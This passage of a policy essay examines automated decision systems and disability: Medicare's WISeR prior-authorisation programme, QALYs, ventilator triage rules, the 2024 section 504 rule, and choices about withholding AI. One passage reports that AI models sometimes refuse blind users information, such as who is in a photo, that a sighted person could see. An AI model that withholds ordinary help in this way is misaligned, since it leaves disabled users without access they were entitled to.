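According to records and interviews, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and questionable refusals. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 patients waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent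 no letters. Genzeon took "full responsibility", and Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

Some refusals looked like software errors to doctors. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a reviewer refused an operation because of numbness, although he had recorded four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal for a mid-back injection. Neither doctor could tell whether a person or a program had misread the file. The head of Humata, the company that reviews Oklahoma's requests, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations, and that the software immediately approves 88 per cent of requests whose records support approval.

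Attempts in Congress to stop the programme have so far failed. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress as a rule, because the programme substantially affects the rights of patients and doctors. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. A stopgap spending law keeps WISeR running until 11 December 2026. Democrats, who led the attempt at repeal, take control of both houses in January.

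CMS could also extend WISeR to other treatments. Its planning papers from 2025 list cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. In April it postponed review of two planned services, including deep brain stimulation, an implant that can reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

### The quality-adjusted life year

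Insurers usually ask whether a treatment is necessary for a patient. Health systems also ask whether it is worth its price, and many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to judge this. A treatment's QALYs are the years of life it adds multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If a treatment improves life without lengthening it, they equal the increase in the weight multiplied by the years the improvement lasts.

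The weights generally come from surveys of the public. In one common method, an interviewer describes a condition and asks how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with it. An answer of five gives the condition a weight of 0.5.

Suppose a drug would give each of two patients ten more years of life. The first would live them in full health, which has a weight of 1, so they count as 10 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The second uses a wheelchair and needs help to breathe at night, so each year has a weight of 0.5 and the ten years count as 5 QALYs. If the health system pays up to $100,000 per QALY, it will pay up to $1 million for the first patient and $500,000 for the second. If the drug costs $700,000, only the first patient gets it.

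Agencies normally assess a drug for everyone with a condition rather than for each patient, so a wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotic as anyone else. The discount falls mostly on drugs that lengthen the lives of people with a disabling disease, such as muscular dystrophy. These drugs count for less because the people who take them remain disabled.

### Why economists defend it

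When a health system with a fixed budget pays for one treatment, it has less money for others. Economists want a common unit so that officials can compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement and see what they would give up by choosing either. Suppose $1 million would either give one patient ten years in full health or relieve severe pain for 100 patients, raising their quality-of-life weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years. The first choice produces 10 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and the second produces 100 × 0.2 × 5 = 100. If officials counted only years of life, the pain treatment would count for nothing, although many of the people it helps are disabled.

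A price limit also gives a health system bargaining power. In 2016 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for England's health service, refused to recommend Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug with a list price of about £104,000 a year. In 2019 the manufacturer agreed to a confidential lower price. This let the health service treat thousands of people it might not otherwise have been able to afford to treat, but patients whose lungs were deteriorating had waited more than three years.

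Defenders of QALYs add that officials who stop using them still have to ration care, and may do it less openly. WISeR's companies don't calculate QALYs, and patients lose treatment partly through paperwork and waiting. These losses are harder to challenge than a published price limit, because a patient whose doctor gave up after a third resubmission may never learn why they weren't treated.

### Why disabled people object

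Disabled people often rate their own lives more highly than others expect. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that 54 per cent of people with serious, persistent disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Members of the public who imagine using a wheelchair may think mostly about losing the use of their legs, and much less about everyday life ten years later.

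The questionnaires can also build in the medical model. The widely used EQ-5D, for example, covers mobility, washing and dressing, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A woman who needs an attendant to dress her gets a poor score for self-care even if the attendant comes every morning and she likes her life. If the state cut the attendant's hours and she could no longer get to work, her score might fall further, and a drug that kept her alive would appear less valuable. The principle that a person's worth does not depend on what they can produce leads to a stronger objection, that no one should rank people's years of life, even with a perfectly conducted survey.

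Basing the weights on disabled people's ratings of their own lives would solve one problem but cause another. If blind people rated their lives at 0.95, ten more years of a blind person's life would count for nearly as much as anyone else's. But a treatment that restored their sight would be worth only 0.05 QALYs a year, and health systems would have little reason to pay for it. The conflict arises because the same number is used to measure both how much a life is worth saving and how much a person would gain from treatment.

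US policymakers have been wary of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for decades. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid treatments by a ranked list, partly because the ranking drew on survey answers that seemed to undervalue disabled lives. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, called for a wider ban.

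### Ventilators in 2020

Some states' plans for the coronavirus pandemic also used a patient's quality of life as a criterion. Hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and states published or revived rules for deciding who should get one. In March 2020 disability organisations complained about several plans to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

Alabama's 2010 triage plan named people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury as poor candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's plan excluded people with advanced neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily life. Other plans gave lower priority to people whom doctors expected to die within several years of recovering, which counted against people with many disabilities that the plans did not name.

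The complaints quickly led four states to change their policies. Alabama withdrew its 2010 criteria about two weeks after the complaint. Pennsylvania removed a list of conditions that automatically lowered a patient's priority and required individual assessment. Tennessee and Utah agreed that hospitals would not take away ventilators that disabled patients bring with them. Utah also agreed to consider only the short-term risk of death and to stop hospitals from pressing patients to refuse resuscitation as a condition of treatment.

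Several states also had to change how hospitals scored patients. Many plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which a hospital's software can calculate from a patient's records. Part of the score depends on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. An alert patient normally gets 15. A man with cerebral palsy who is awake but has never spoken gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11. The organ failure score then adds two points, as if his nervous system were failing, which could move him into a lower-priority group. Hospitals can avoid this by scoring him against his usual condition, but only if staff know that he has never spoken.

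Few hospitals rationed ventilators under the published plans, so the plans probably caused fewer deaths than people feared. But doctors could also judge a disabled patient's life to be worth less without a triage formula or software. Michael Hickson, a 46-year-old Black man who was quadriplegic and had a brain injury, caught the virus in Texas that spring. His wife recorded a doctor telling her that treatment would not improve his quality of life. The hospital moved him to hospice care, where he died in June. It said that he was too ill to benefit from treatment and that his court-appointed guardian had agreed.

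### The 2024 rule under section 504

In May 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies section 504's ban on disability discrimination to treatment decisions. It binds hospitals, state Medicaid agencies, Medicare Advantage insurers and other organisations that receive HHS money. They may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability, a judgement that the patient will be a burden on others, or a belief that a disabled life has less value or is not worth living. They also may not refuse to treat a disabled patient's separate condition if they would offer the treatment to a similar patient without the disability.

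Doctors can still use their clinical judgement to decline a treatment that would not work for the patient, or one that they would not give anyone in the same medical position. For example, a surgeon can refuse a heart transplant because the patient's lungs would not survive the operation, but not because the patient has Down's syndrome.

A separate provision bars organisations from denying people a service, or offering it on worse terms, by using any measure, assessment or tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. In the example of the two patients, a state Medicaid agency could not use the second patient's 5 QALYs to refuse the drug. The ban also applies when an organisation acts through a contractor, so an agency can't avoid it by buying software or a consultant's report.

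The provision does not ban all uses of QALYs. Academics can still use them, and agencies have room to measure how much a treatment improves life. The provision also gives little help to the woman with multiple sclerosis, because the insurer that stops paying on day 17 has not discounted the value of her added years. She would have to argue that the insurer failed to make reasonable adjustments to its ordinary practice for her disability, which section 504 has long required.

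These provisions took effect in July 2024 and appear to still be in force in December 2026. Texas and sixteen other states sued over the rule in September 2024, but their case focused on gender dysphoria and the duty to provide services in the community. In December 2025 HHS proposed changing the rule's coverage of gender dysphoria, which would leave the provisions on treatment and value unchanged. The provisions' effect depends largely on whether the civil rights office acts on complaints as quickly as it did in 2020.

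### Other ways of counting

Researchers have proposed measures that do not discount a disabled person's added years. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US non-profit that assesses drug prices, reports the "equal value of life years gained" alongside the QALY. This measure gives every added year the same weight for all patients and still counts improvements in quality of life during the years a patient would have lived anyway. Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed "health years in total", which adds the years gained to any improvement in quality of life over the patient's remaining years, including the added ones.

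The table compares the measures for three patients who would each die immediately without treatment and live ten years with it. For simplicity, it gives each added year a weight of 1 under the equal-value measure, although the institute uses about 0.85, the American average.

| Patient | QALYs | Equal value of life years | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled, weight 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
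| Disabled, weight stays at 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Disabled, treatment raises weight from 0.5 to 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

The equal value measure removes the discount, but it cannot distinguish a drug that keeps a patient alive in constant pain from one that also relieves the pain. A disabled patient would want the health system to pay more for the second drug, and the health years in total measure would allow that. But officials who used this measure to divide a fixed budget would produce fewer QALYs overall, and some patients without disabilities would lose treatments. People who believe that every year of life has equal worth should accept these losses, but they should expect others to notice them.

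All three measures still use survey weights for improvements in quality, so they still depend on the questions about washing and dressing. A health system could also let disabled people choose the survey questions and who answers them, or discuss each drug with its likely users before setting a limit. Either change would come closer to Sins Invalid's principle of leadership, though patients' groups often take money from drug companies and can't be the only judges of a price.

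### Which harms come from the software?

Some of these harms would remain even if the software made no mistakes. Better software or a more careful clinician would have kept WISeR's reviewers from misreading Webb's notes and refusing his patient for numbness that the patient did not have. But even if nH Predict forecast the average stay perfectly, the woman with multiple sclerosis would still lose her place on day 17, because the insurer treats an average as a limit. An error-free QALY calculation would still count her added years for less, and Alabama's ventilator plan needed no software.

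Testing and appeals can correct a misread file, but they do little about the rule behind a decision, because a reviewer normally has to apply the rule as it stands. In 2020 disabled people got ventilator plans changed by challenging what the plans required. Checking that a hospital had added up the score correctly would not have helped them.

The separation is not complete, because cheap software makes some rules practical to enforce. Patients suing another insurer, Cigna, allege that its system let doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. Without such a system, an insurer that wanted to refuse those claims would have had to pay doctors to open the files. WISeR's companies pay for their own reviews, so they keep more of what they earn from refusals when software makes reviews cheaper. An insurer or agency can then apply the same rule to millions more people, including many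 for whom nobody would otherwise have enforced it.

Congress may cut off WISeR's funding. That would free patients in the six states from the companies' errors and their incentive to refuse approval, but CMS stresses that WISeR never changed Medicare's coverage criteria. Medicare would still apply those criteria when it received a claim, and a disabled patient whose treatment the criteria exclude would still have to persuade CMS to change them.

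## When should an automated system be withheld, and whom does withholding harm?

Members of Congress who want to end WISeR's funding are trying to withdraw a system that companies already run. An organisation can also withhold a system before anyone uses it, or allow it only on certain terms. It has four main choices:

- Refuse the system for good, because no improvement would make the use acceptable.
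- Suspend it until somebody meets stated conditions. Judge Marshall did this in 2016 when he stopped Arkansas's cuts until the state corrected its letters.
- Let people opt out, so that a person decides their case or the organisation uses another method.
- Introduce it under the control of the people it affects, who decide what it is for and can stop it.

Withholding an automated system can hurt disabled people. When an agency refuses a system, the people it would have harmed are better off, but others lose a service they could have used, or wait longer for a decision from an official who may be no fairer than the system.

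### Uses that better software would not justify

Suppose a video interview tool could detect depression perfectly from a candidate's voice. American applicants with depression can generally keep their condition private until they have a job offer. The tool would take that choice away from all of them, including those a less accurate tool would miss. Improving its accuracy would make it more harmful, so employers should not use it at all. A clinic might still offer the same tool to patients who wanted it, so a decision to withhold it should specify the use as well as the technology.

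The same reasoning applies to a program that scores how much a disabled patient's life is worth.

People who favour refusal also argue that a bad rule looks like a measurement once software applies it. A woman can argue with a nurse who offers her four hours of care, but an official who reads "four hours" from a screen may think there is nothing to discuss. Bennett and Keyes had the same worry about autism diagnosis. However, a rule can survive without software, as Alabama's ventilator plan did, so refusal does the most good when an organisation could not afford to apply the rule by hand.

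Refusing a system at the start is also easier than withdrawing it once people depend on it. In her talk *Against Technoableist AI*, Ashley Shew, a disabled philosopher of technology, describes a bionic eye company that collapsed and left its customers without sight. Another company moved away from a product for people on lower incomes, leaving them with useless cochlear implants and nobody to repair them. Shew notes that some of her cases do not involve AI, but a blind employee whose job depends on one firm's image-description software runs a similar risk.

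### What refusal leaves in place

Withholding an automated system usually leaves decisions to people, and human employers penalise a reported disability more heavily than most language models do when sorting résumés. It can also leave people waiting a long time for a decision.

Access to Work is a British government scheme that pays for interpreters, assistants and equipment beyond what employers must provide. In March 2026 it had a backlog of about 66,000 cases, three times as many as four years earlier, according to Workplace Journal's *Access to Work delays leave disabled workers facing job and health risks* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions aimed to process applications within 25 working days but was telling people processing could take up to 37 weeks.

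RNID, a charity for deaf people, surveyed 358 people who are deaf, deafblind or have hearing loss and who had dealt with the Access to Work scheme. In its report *Access to Work* (2026), 8 per cent said they had lost a job opportunity while they waited, and 3 per cent said they had failed their probation before the support arrived. For these people, a late decision had the same effect as a refusal.

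RNID blames the waits partly on outdated infrastructure and manual procedures. Managers told a parliamentary committee that new computer systems would help staff make better decisions and that waits should fall over the next two years, according to Graeae's *Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2026), a plain-language guide from a disabled-led theatre company. Campaigners who opposed every new system would prolong the waits.

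But software can shorten a queue without deciding whose award to cut. It could renew an award automatically when a person's job and needs have not changed, and pass every proposed cut to a member of staff. Officials say that reductions at renewal come from applying existing guidance more consistently, so they might object that some old awards were too generous. They could still keep paying the old award until somebody had decided. That would also help people whose awards expire while they wait, some of whom now run up thousands of pounds in interpreter bills that the scheme may never repay.

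### How disabled Australians tell just uses from unjust ones

*This robot is dictating her next steps in life*, a 2025 study in the journal *AI and Society*, draws on discussions in which disabled Australians distinguished "more just" from "less just" uses of automated systems. Jackie Leach Scully, a bioethicist, is among its authors. Debates about ethical AI mostly concern accountability, transparency and fairness. These participants were influenced most by four other concerns:

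- self-determination, or whether people can still direct their own lives;
- caring relationships, and what automation does to them;
- recognition of a person's identity;
- the political and economic reasons for automating.

When a council installs motion sensors in the home of a woman with dementia, it matters under these criteria whether she agreed to them, whether her daughter visits more or less as a result, and whether the council's aim was to dismiss the night staff. The same sensors could be just in one home and unjust in another, and a test of their accuracy would not show the difference.

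The criteria can conflict. Sensors that the council bought purely to save money may give the woman freedom by letting her stay out of a nursing home. The motive still matters, because it helps predict whether the council will send somebody when the sensors fail.

Some participants in similar discussions wanted less human involvement. For *Automating Misrecognition*, Scully, van Toorn and Gendera (2025) held discussion groups with 24 disabled people and 12 members of the public who did not describe themselves as disabled. They used four fictional cases: surveillance of an elderly person with dementia, a computerised assessment for disability support, AI screening of job applicants, and an automated child welfare assessment. A facilitator changed details during the discussion to find out which ones changed people's minds.

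All four disabled groups complained that automated systems fail to recognise people, a point that hardly came up in the non-disabled groups. They meant that the systems don't account for how varied disability is or what disabled people know about their own needs, and cannot acknowledge someone as an individual. One woman said of her automated assessment that "none of these questions fitted".

Yet participants who dealt regularly with benefits, health or disability agencies were more likely to have mixed views about keeping a person involved. Susan said, "I firmly believe [in] taking away the human element," because she knew people who had missed out on support when a worker at Centrelink, the benefits agency, disliked them. Centrelink staff had told Simon there was nothing wrong with him, and he thought a computer "can't be any worse". Robodebt, which ran through the same agency, is a reason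 to doubt him. Paula hoped that a computer would not judge people by their appearance or voice, but some interview software does.

Scully and colleagues show that a rule requiring a human decision in every case would suit some disabled people and fail others, though with 24 disabled participants they cannot show how common each view is. They also warn that people who review the software's results do not always correct them, and sometimes use them as cover for their own prejudices.

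### AI as access

The mutual aid organisation Stimpunks uses AI tools and publishes its reservations about them. It reports that many neurodivergent people (people who are autistic, have ADHD or otherwise think in ways that institutions treat as abnormal) use chatbots to plan, organise their thoughts and get through the day. Stimpunks emphasises "assistance without judgment". An autistic person who suppresses mannerisms all day at work to avoid trouble can ask a chatbot for help without having to suppress them.

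Stimpunks cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology in which 73 per cent of American students with formal disability support reported back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63 per cent of other students. This suggests that a ban would affect disabled students somewhat more, though the survey does not show that the tools helped them.

A workplace ban can do the same. An employer that forbids chatbots and automatic notetakers to protect confidential data also stops a dyslexic clerk from using a chatbot to check her emails, or a deaf colleague from using captions to follow a meeting. Either can ask for an exception as an accommodation, but the clerk would have to reveal a disability she may have kept private. Stimpunks argues that shaming people for using AI makes them hide it. Hidden use also puts the employer's confidential data into a tool that nobody has checked.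 Approving one secure tool for all staff would protect the data without making anybody disclose a disability.

Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper, in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, a zine that applies disability justice to generative AI, argue that its supposed benefits help nobody, disabled or not, and ask readers whether they are prepared to refuse it. This goes too far because it overrides the judgement of disabled people who say the tools help them. But the tools also harm others. Shew (2024), in *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures*, warns that chatbots repeat and amplify biased material about disability, most of it by non-disabled writers. Stimpunks adds that AI companies copied disabled artists' work without consent or payment, and that AI output now competes with those artists for sales.

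Stimpunks judges each use of AI separately. It has a stricter policy on AI-generated art than on text because it wants to support disabled artists, and it refuses to shame individuals who use a chatbot to cope. An organisation can do this without deciding whether AI as a whole is good for disabled people.

*Nothing About Us Without Us*, by a neurodivergent writer, observes that many people building with AI seem to be neurodivergent too. She also describes herself as a relatively privileged white woman whose partner helps to support her. Disabled people who can choose their tools and hours are better placed to gain from AI than those whose benefits agency chooses for them.

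### Three cases from *Cripping AI*

*Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for an alternative to both refusing AI and merely making it accessible. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, and crip theory is scholarship that challenges the idea of a normal body or mind. Tang and colleagues want developers to expose the assumptions about normality in their systems, treat disabled people's knowledge as expertise, and recognise the work disabled people do to make things accessible. They apply these ideas to three technologies.

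Inventors have often promoted gloves that turn sign language handshapes into English characters. Deaf communities objected that the gloves miss facial expressions, which are an essential part of signing. More advanced systems learn from recordings of interpreters, who are often hearing. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10 per cent could fully understand the interpreting on television, because hearing interpreters usually follow Chinese grammar. A system that matched such interpreters perfectly could therefore still be hard for deaf viewers to understand.

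Asking deaf users for feedback may not reveal that an avatar signs poorly. Many have tolerated poor interpreting all their lives, and the deaf scholar De Meulder expects some to treat a signing avatar as "another signing style they'll have to put up with". Tang and colleagues would give priority to tools that directly benefit deaf people or help hearing people learn to sign, whereas current sign-language gloves have to be worn by the deaf person.

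Software that describes images to blind people learns mostly from descriptions by sighted workers, who often don't know what a blind person wants to find out. Tests usually count all errors equally, but misidentifying a toilet sign matters more to a blind person than getting a shade of blue wrong. Navigation systems often choose the widest open path, although blind people use objects along the way to work out where they are. Tang and colleagues suggest offering several descriptions for users to compare, along with a link to human help.

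Withholding a capability can itself cause harm. Companies limit what their models will reveal, partly to protect privacy, and so may refuse to tell a blind user who is in a photograph, even though a sighted person can see who it is. Tang and colleagues want policies that weigh access against the interests of bystanders. One compromise would let users store the faces of friends and relatives who agree to it, which would help at a party without identifying strangers in the street.

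Voice assistants often cut off people who stutter when they pause, and some captioning systems delete stutters by default. Most speech datasets record what a listener can hear, but stuttering also involves sensations and tactics that only the speaker notices, such as switching to an easier word. When people who stutter checked a widely cited dataset, they disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the clips.

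AImpower.org, the non-profit where three of the four authors work, collected its own data, guided by people who stutter. They chose what to record, including unscripted conversations with one another, and helped write the rules for labelling the data. Some wanted captions to keep their stutters because they see them as part of who they are.

This is a working example of a system introduced partly under the control of the people it affects. But the community controls a dataset, not the products of the companies that sell voice assistants, and AImpower.org is still investigating how community members could oversee the data in the long run. The authors also have the strongest claim to speak from experience about stuttering, since one of them stutters, none is deaf or blind, and only one knows any sign language. They acknowledge that many disabled people dislike the word "crip", and that familiarity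 with disability justice can be a sign of privilege.

### Tools imposed to save money

Claire Glasman, a London campaigner with cerebral palsy, had an Access to Work grant from 2016 until August 2025 for a support worker 32 hours a week. She waited almost a year for a decision on renewal. She told the parliamentary committee that in her first assessment call she was told "AI can replace the existing support worker". In *Disabled people are told AI bots can replace support workers*, Foot reports that the department apologised for the delay and was hiring 500 more staff. The department's reply, as he quotes it, does not mention AI.

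One remark in one call does not prove a policy, but officials have a strong financial reason to look for cheaper substitutes. Parallel Parliament's *Access to Work Scheme* (2026), a record of a Commons debate, reports that spending on the scheme reached £321 million in 2024–25, twice as much in real terms as in 2018–19, and that 71 per cent of it went on support workers. Sign language interpreters cost £62.8 million for about 3,210 people, an average of nearly £20,000 each a year, and captioning software costs a tiny fraction of that.

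Substitution can also happen without anyone ordering it. In RNID's survey, 20 per cent of people with awards relied more on automatic or AI subtitles because their funding fell short. RNID campaigns on this issue and recruited partly through its own networks, so the true share may be lower. One deaf manager had to follow a training course through speech-to-text software while the trainer stood too far from the microphone. She barely passed, and her employer promoted a colleague she had been managing. Another respondent, whose AI notetaker missed voices, "zone[d] out in meetings". For people whose first language is British Sign Language, even perfect English captions may be hard to follow.

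Yet technology suited another respondent very well, and he now works more independently. His case manager knew what equipment was available, told him about things he had never heard of, and asked how he preferred to communicate. A good test of whether a tool improves access or cuts support is whether the person would still choose it if an interpreter or assistant cost them nothing. If a deaf accountant prefers captions for a ten-minute update and an interpreter for her appraisal, the scheme can save money on the update without harming her and spend it on somebody else in the queue. If the scheme makes that choice for her, it is imposing the saving on her.

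The pressure to use a device predates chatbots. *Imagining alternative futures with augmentative and alternative communication*, a manifesto about communication aids, objects that people whose speech is hard to understand often have to use a machine even when someone who knows them could repeat their words. It draws on Sins Invalid's principles, including interdependence, and treats help from a person as an equally good way to communicate. A council that measures success by independence would prefer the machine, which is also cheaper.

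### Is opting out a real choice?

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 job seekers in 2024. The job seekers complained that hiring systems misrepresented their careers and treated them impersonally. Some used their own AI tools to get past the screening and taught one another how it worked. Others avoided certain systems, which Imteyaz and colleagues call "strategic refusal" and regard as a way to regain control.

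Refusing an automated tool can reduce an applicant's chance of an interview. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of an interview at each of 20 employers, and 15 of them use a tool she refuses. Her chance of getting at least one interview falls from 88 to 41 per cent. If the tool would have rejected her every time, she loses nothing and saves the time she would have spent applying, but she can't know that in advance. The 15 employers also don't learn why she never applied.

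A long wait can also make an opt-out meaningless. If Access to Work applicants could get an automated decision today or wait 37 weeks for a member of staff to decide, nearly everyone would choose the automated decision, including people who distrusted it. The department could then report that applicants preferred automation. New York's notice rule has a related weakness, because employers can refuse a request for a different assessment.

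An opt-out is meaningful only if people learn about it before the system assesses them, can use it without giving a reason, and wait about as long for a decision as they otherwise would. The person who decides must also be free to reach a different result from the system's. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes a related demand by Mankoff and colleagues that AI systems should be "interpretable, overridable, and support accessible verifiability", so that a blind user, for example, could check the output herself. Publishing the results and waiting times of both routes would show whether choosing one put people at a disadvantage.

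Under those conditions, an opt-out handles the disagreement among Australians well, because Susan could choose the computer and those who want a person to acknowledge their situation could have one. But it works badly for shared rules such as budget formulas. Someone who opts out of the formula still competes for the same money as everyone in it, and if the formula sets the total, a sympathetic official has little left to give her.

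### When each choice is best supported

Control by those affected comes closest to Sins Invalid's principle of leadership, but developers rarely offer it. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications*, a review of health-related research from 2015 to 2025, found that disabled people had only a marginal part in that research. Control would include the power to reject a system, because if a panel can comment on a home care formula but not stop it, the agency remains in charge. Panels also tend to attract people who can travel and sit through meetings, so an agency would need to pay members, provide attendants, and seek out people with the highest needs.

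| Choice | Best supported when | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The use would be wrong even if the software made no mistakes, or the organisation needs the software to enforce an unjust rule | People who want the same technology for another purpose |
| Suspend | Somebody can fix the faults, and people keep their existing support meanwhile | New applicants, who have no support to keep |
| Let people opt out | Disabled people disagree about what they want, and the alternative is as quick and as good | People who never hear of the option |
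| Introduce under users' control | The system meets a need that disabled people have identified, and they can change or stop it | Disabled people whom the controlling group does not represent |

Withholding a system is hardest to judge when nobody yet knows whether it will help. In Idaho, a court had the state restore participants' earlier budgets, so they could wait for a better formula. When people have a fallback like this, suspension does them little harm, and the agency should have to prove its case before resuming. A deaf woman who starts a new job without an interpreter cannot wait in the same way. For people in her position, it would be better to start a small trial that they help to run, and to pay for an interpreter until they have judged the results.

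## How can the principles be turned into an evaluation of a real system?

An agency needs a way to decide whether to refuse a system, suspend it, let people opt out or hand control to its users. Sins Invalid's ten principles, written for organisers, do not provide one. Several writers have since applied disability justice to AI, and although none sets out a procedure, their proposals contain most of the parts of one.

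### What writers on disability justice and AI propose

In the scholarly overview *AI Ethics for Disability Justice*, Gaeta finds that debates about AI ethics have paid less attention to disability than to race, gender and sexuality. Gaeta looks for ableism across the full life cycle of a system, and takes from transformative justice the aim of finding the root causes of harm. An evaluation that starts when the software is ready for testing misses the decision to build it. Root causes are harder to evaluate because there is no set point at which to stop tracing them.

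Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), in *Disability data futures*, each describe a change they think is within reach:

- Denis Newman-Griffis imagines a health record that patients, clinicians and the people who support the patient write together. Software would help organise their accounts and keep the disagreements visible.
- Bonnielin Swenor wants better data on who is disabled. Surveys mostly ask how well people function, which misses many people with long COVID or psychiatric disabilities. Of thirty national surveys by the US government, none had procedures to make taking part accessible.
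- Rupa Valdez would involve disabled communities from the start, including in deciding which problems AI should address.
- Gillian Mason wants disabled people to lead the institutions that build and regulate AI, with money behind them.

Valdez and Mason matter most for an evaluation because they deal with who decides. The shared health record, for example, would draw on wearable devices and sensors as well as on what people write. A patient might welcome this if it convinced her doctor that her pain gets worse in the evening, but an insurer looking for a reason to end her nursing home stay would welcome it too.

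Meier Galblum Haigh runs the Disability Culture Lab, a non-profit that tries to change how the public sees disability. In an interview published by the Mozilla Foundation, Galblum Haigh said that ideally the people most affected by AI would be in charge of regulating it. Galblum Haigh thinks governments and technology companies will not hand over that power, so disabled people will have to organise to get it. Galblum Haigh also hopes that AI will shorten the working week and cut the hours that disabled people spend on paperwork.

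*Nothing About Us Without Us* asks the earlier question of whether a system should exist. Deaf people might say they would feel most included if every elementary school taught sign language, and in that case, the essay argues, an app is not the answer. Its writer promises to apply each of the ten principles to AI in a later essay. This one does not explain how to settle a disputed case.

The most practical model is Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard that rests on Canadian accessibility law and does not invoke disability justice. Organisations that follow it announce their plans to use AI, even if they think a system won't affect disabled people. They pay disabled people to test the system, offer an equivalent human alternative, and halt the system if it stops being accessible or fair. Disability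 organisations help set the limits for unacceptable harm, but on most other matters they give "input" or "feedback", so an organisation using AI could listen to every objection and still go ahead.

*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a toolkit for developers who must comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act mentions disability in six places and treats it narrowly, as a vulnerability. The toolkit adds the social model of disability and advice drawn from disability justice. It focuses this advice on user interfaces, where its makers think developers can most easily improve, but developers have usually decided what a system is for before they design its interface.

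### A procedure in five steps

The procedure below combines these proposals with lessons from Arkansas and Robodebt. Neither Sins Invalid nor any of these writers has endorsed it. It relies on a panel made up mostly of disabled people the system would affect. Disabled people's organisations would choose the members, and whoever proposes the system would pay them.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who can stop the process |
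|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the past harm | Complaints, appeals and rulings about earlier decisions of the same kind, and accounts from people who gave up or never applied | The panel, until the organisation opens its records |
| 2. Ask who decided to automate, and why | Minutes, forecasts of savings, the vendor's offer, and the alternatives considered, including ones without software | The panel, if the organisation will not explain itself or if no design could make the purpose acceptable |
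| 3. Test with the people most affected | Paid trials with the testers' own equipment, paired tests that change one detail, and results for each group | Any tester whom the system shuts out can force a pause, and the panel decides when to resume |
| 4. Decide whether to introduce or withhold | Test results, limits set in advance, and the same figures for the present arrangement | Either the organisation or the panel, since both must agree to go ahead |
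| 5. Agree on repair, appeal and withdrawal | A signed agreement that sets money aside, names the person responsible and says what will replace the system | The panel before launch, and the panel or an appeal body afterwards |

Evaluators need to limit which past harms they consider in the first step, or they will never finish it. A past harm belongs in the evaluation if knowing about it would change what the evaluators test or what the organisation promises. A firm's history of rejecting applicants who had been ill would change the test of a tool that ranks résumés, but Carrie Buck's sterilisation would not.

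The second step requires documents that outsiders often cannot get. Members of the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People noticed that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept investigating them for fraud and finding nothing. Van Toorn reports that they suspected an automated system, occupied the foyer of a department office to demand answers, and later prepared to ask a court to make the department disclose whether its software targeted disabled people. An organisation that wants a panel's agreement should provide such information at the start. It should also write the information in plain language, as Sins Invalid has now done with its principles, because otherwise people with intellectual disabilities will have little chance of serving on the panel.

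In the third step, one tester's failure proves that a barrier exists, but not how many people will encounter it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others often distrust or ignore disabled people's testimony without good reason. If the organisation doubts a tester's account, it should repeat the test. Collecting more data often cannot replace this testing. Suppose one worker in a thousand types with a head pointer. Even if a dataset included these workers in exact proportion, they would be outnumbered 999 to one, and a model trained on it would still make poor predictions about them. Accessibility Standards Canada calls this "statistical discrimination", and its solution is to let disabled people choose to have the decision made another way.

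Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate, is relevant to the fourth step. In its public register, the city said that it had checked the model for bias by characteristics such as age and nationality, and that it would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city revised the model when early tests showed bias, but scrapped it after some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. Amsterdam could stop because it had treated the pilot as a real test. Applicants were still subject to the old way of choosing whom to investigate, so a panel needs figures for that method too.

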